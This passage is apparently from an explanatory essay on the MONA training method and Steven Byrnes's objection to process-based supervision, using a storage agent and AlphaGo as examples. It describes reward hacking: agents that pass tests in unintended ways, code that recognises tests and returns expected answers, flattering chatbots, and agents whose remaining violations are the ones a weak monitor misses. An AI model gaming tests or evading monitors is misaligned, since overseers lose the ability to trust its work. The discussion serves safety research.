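This limits how developers should use trial runs. Running the quarterly report on a test copy is a good way to decide whether to allow a deletion. But if developers also use the result to score the agent's earlier steps in training, the agent can learn to pass the test in ways nobody intended, perhaps by choosing tables the test doesn't cover.

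The rule can be relaxed. In the comments on his blog post with Farquhar and Lindner, also titled *MONA*, Shah recommends letting the overseer of an agent that uses a computer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He considers this safe and expects it to prevent many simple mistakes.

### Good plans that nobody can follow

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. It was move 37 of their second game. An overseer scoring the move in advance would have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

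AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward only approximates what people want, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands may be a real improvement, or it may exploit a flaw in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't rely on being able to tell which. Training with MONA means giving up such improvements in order to avoid the exploits.

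Training on an overseer's expectations can discourage ordinary good steps as well as brilliant ones. Suppose the storage agent proposes to open the longest entry in each copied table and compare it with the original. An overseer who has never met a tool that shortens text might see only extra work and score the step lower than going straight to the deletion. Training would then discourage the one check that would have saved the data. The agent could explain its reasons before the overseer scores the step. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make hacks within a single step more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can also win approval for a bad step.

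The overseer's ability doesn't strictly limit the agent's, however, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised. The researchers also prove that an agent that follows the MONA score perfectly will do at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do from each new situation. But earlier evidence gives little reason to expect such correct estimates from people judging complicated plans.

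MONA also does not address single steps that look good but are bad. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Some agents did this, though a penalty for long code meant they had no net gain in reward. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is another example, since each flattering reply gets immediate approval. In the storage plan, an overseer who expects nobody to miss the tables would score the deletion highly in training for the same reason that an approver would allow it.

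Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately, and to ensure it is too small to do unacceptable harm. The two requirements conflict for some actions. Deleting a table takes one short command, and splitting it into smaller commands wouldn't make its effects easier to foresee, so taking the command away from the agent would help more.

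### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same idea before the MONA paper, calling it "process-based supervision". He agrees that it would stop training from rewarding harmful strategies that nobody had noticed. His main objection is that a very capable agent trained this way might be unable to accomplish anything significant.

Byrnes compares a MONA-style agent to an employee who doesn't care about a project. The employee still expects to meet the boss next week and answer for how things went, but the agent is trained only on how its next step would look to a reviewer. Any progress on the project therefore has to come from the reviewer's ability to tell useful steps from useless ones.

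He gives the example of an agent designing an aircraft that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but to reward it properly, the reviewer has to see that it is better than thousands of similar questions that would contribute nothing. That takes the understanding the agent built up while working on the design, and the reviewer would have to redo much of the project to gain it.

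Steps that gather information are especially hard to score. Suppose the agent asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure about one rule. The reviewer can't see whether the agent is really unsure, and the training rewards claims of uncertainty whenever they make a purchase look sensible. According to Byrnes, the agent would learn to seek information that the reviewer thinks is useful, which may not be the information the agent lacks.

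Byrnes expects this training to reduce the performance of weaker AI systems only slightly, or even improve it, but to reduce performance severely once systems are capable enough to transform society. His argument assumes that those more capable systems will learn by planning with a model of the world and refining their estimates of what is valuable, and he says it may not apply to systems built like today's language models.

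In the discussion of the blog post, Shah is more hopeful about a less capable agent. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can approve going back on the next step and then approve "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This is a fair answer for mistakes that show up at once and are easy to undo, but shortened text in a copied table doesn't show up on the next screen, and a bolt of the wrong steel might not fail for years.

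Overseers can also spend far longer scoring an action in training than approving one live. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could spend thousands of hours researching the consequences of one action, since the agent doesn't have to wait for the answer during real work. This would help with the missing context, but the amount of work involved supports Byrnes's point about redoing the project. The language-model experiments can't settle the matter, because each task had only two steps and the overseer needed almost no background to judge them.

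### When the trade is worth making

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the AI systems of that time with MONA. Those systems did little serious reward hacking, the possible harm was limited, and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, and presented MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. Their advice depends on how capable agents are and how much harm they can do, so it may not apply to later systems.

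They make an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Likewise, penalising only the violations a monitor detects may produce an agent whose remaining violations are the ones the monitor misses.

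Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how well developers can measure what they want. When a program can check the finished work completely, as with a Go game or a formal proof, ordinary training sacrifices less inventiveness and carries little risk. When an agent can easily satisfy the measurements in the wrong way and a failure would do serious harm, accepting a less inventive agent makes more sense. A storage agent rewarded for lower bills and matching row counts is closer to the second case.
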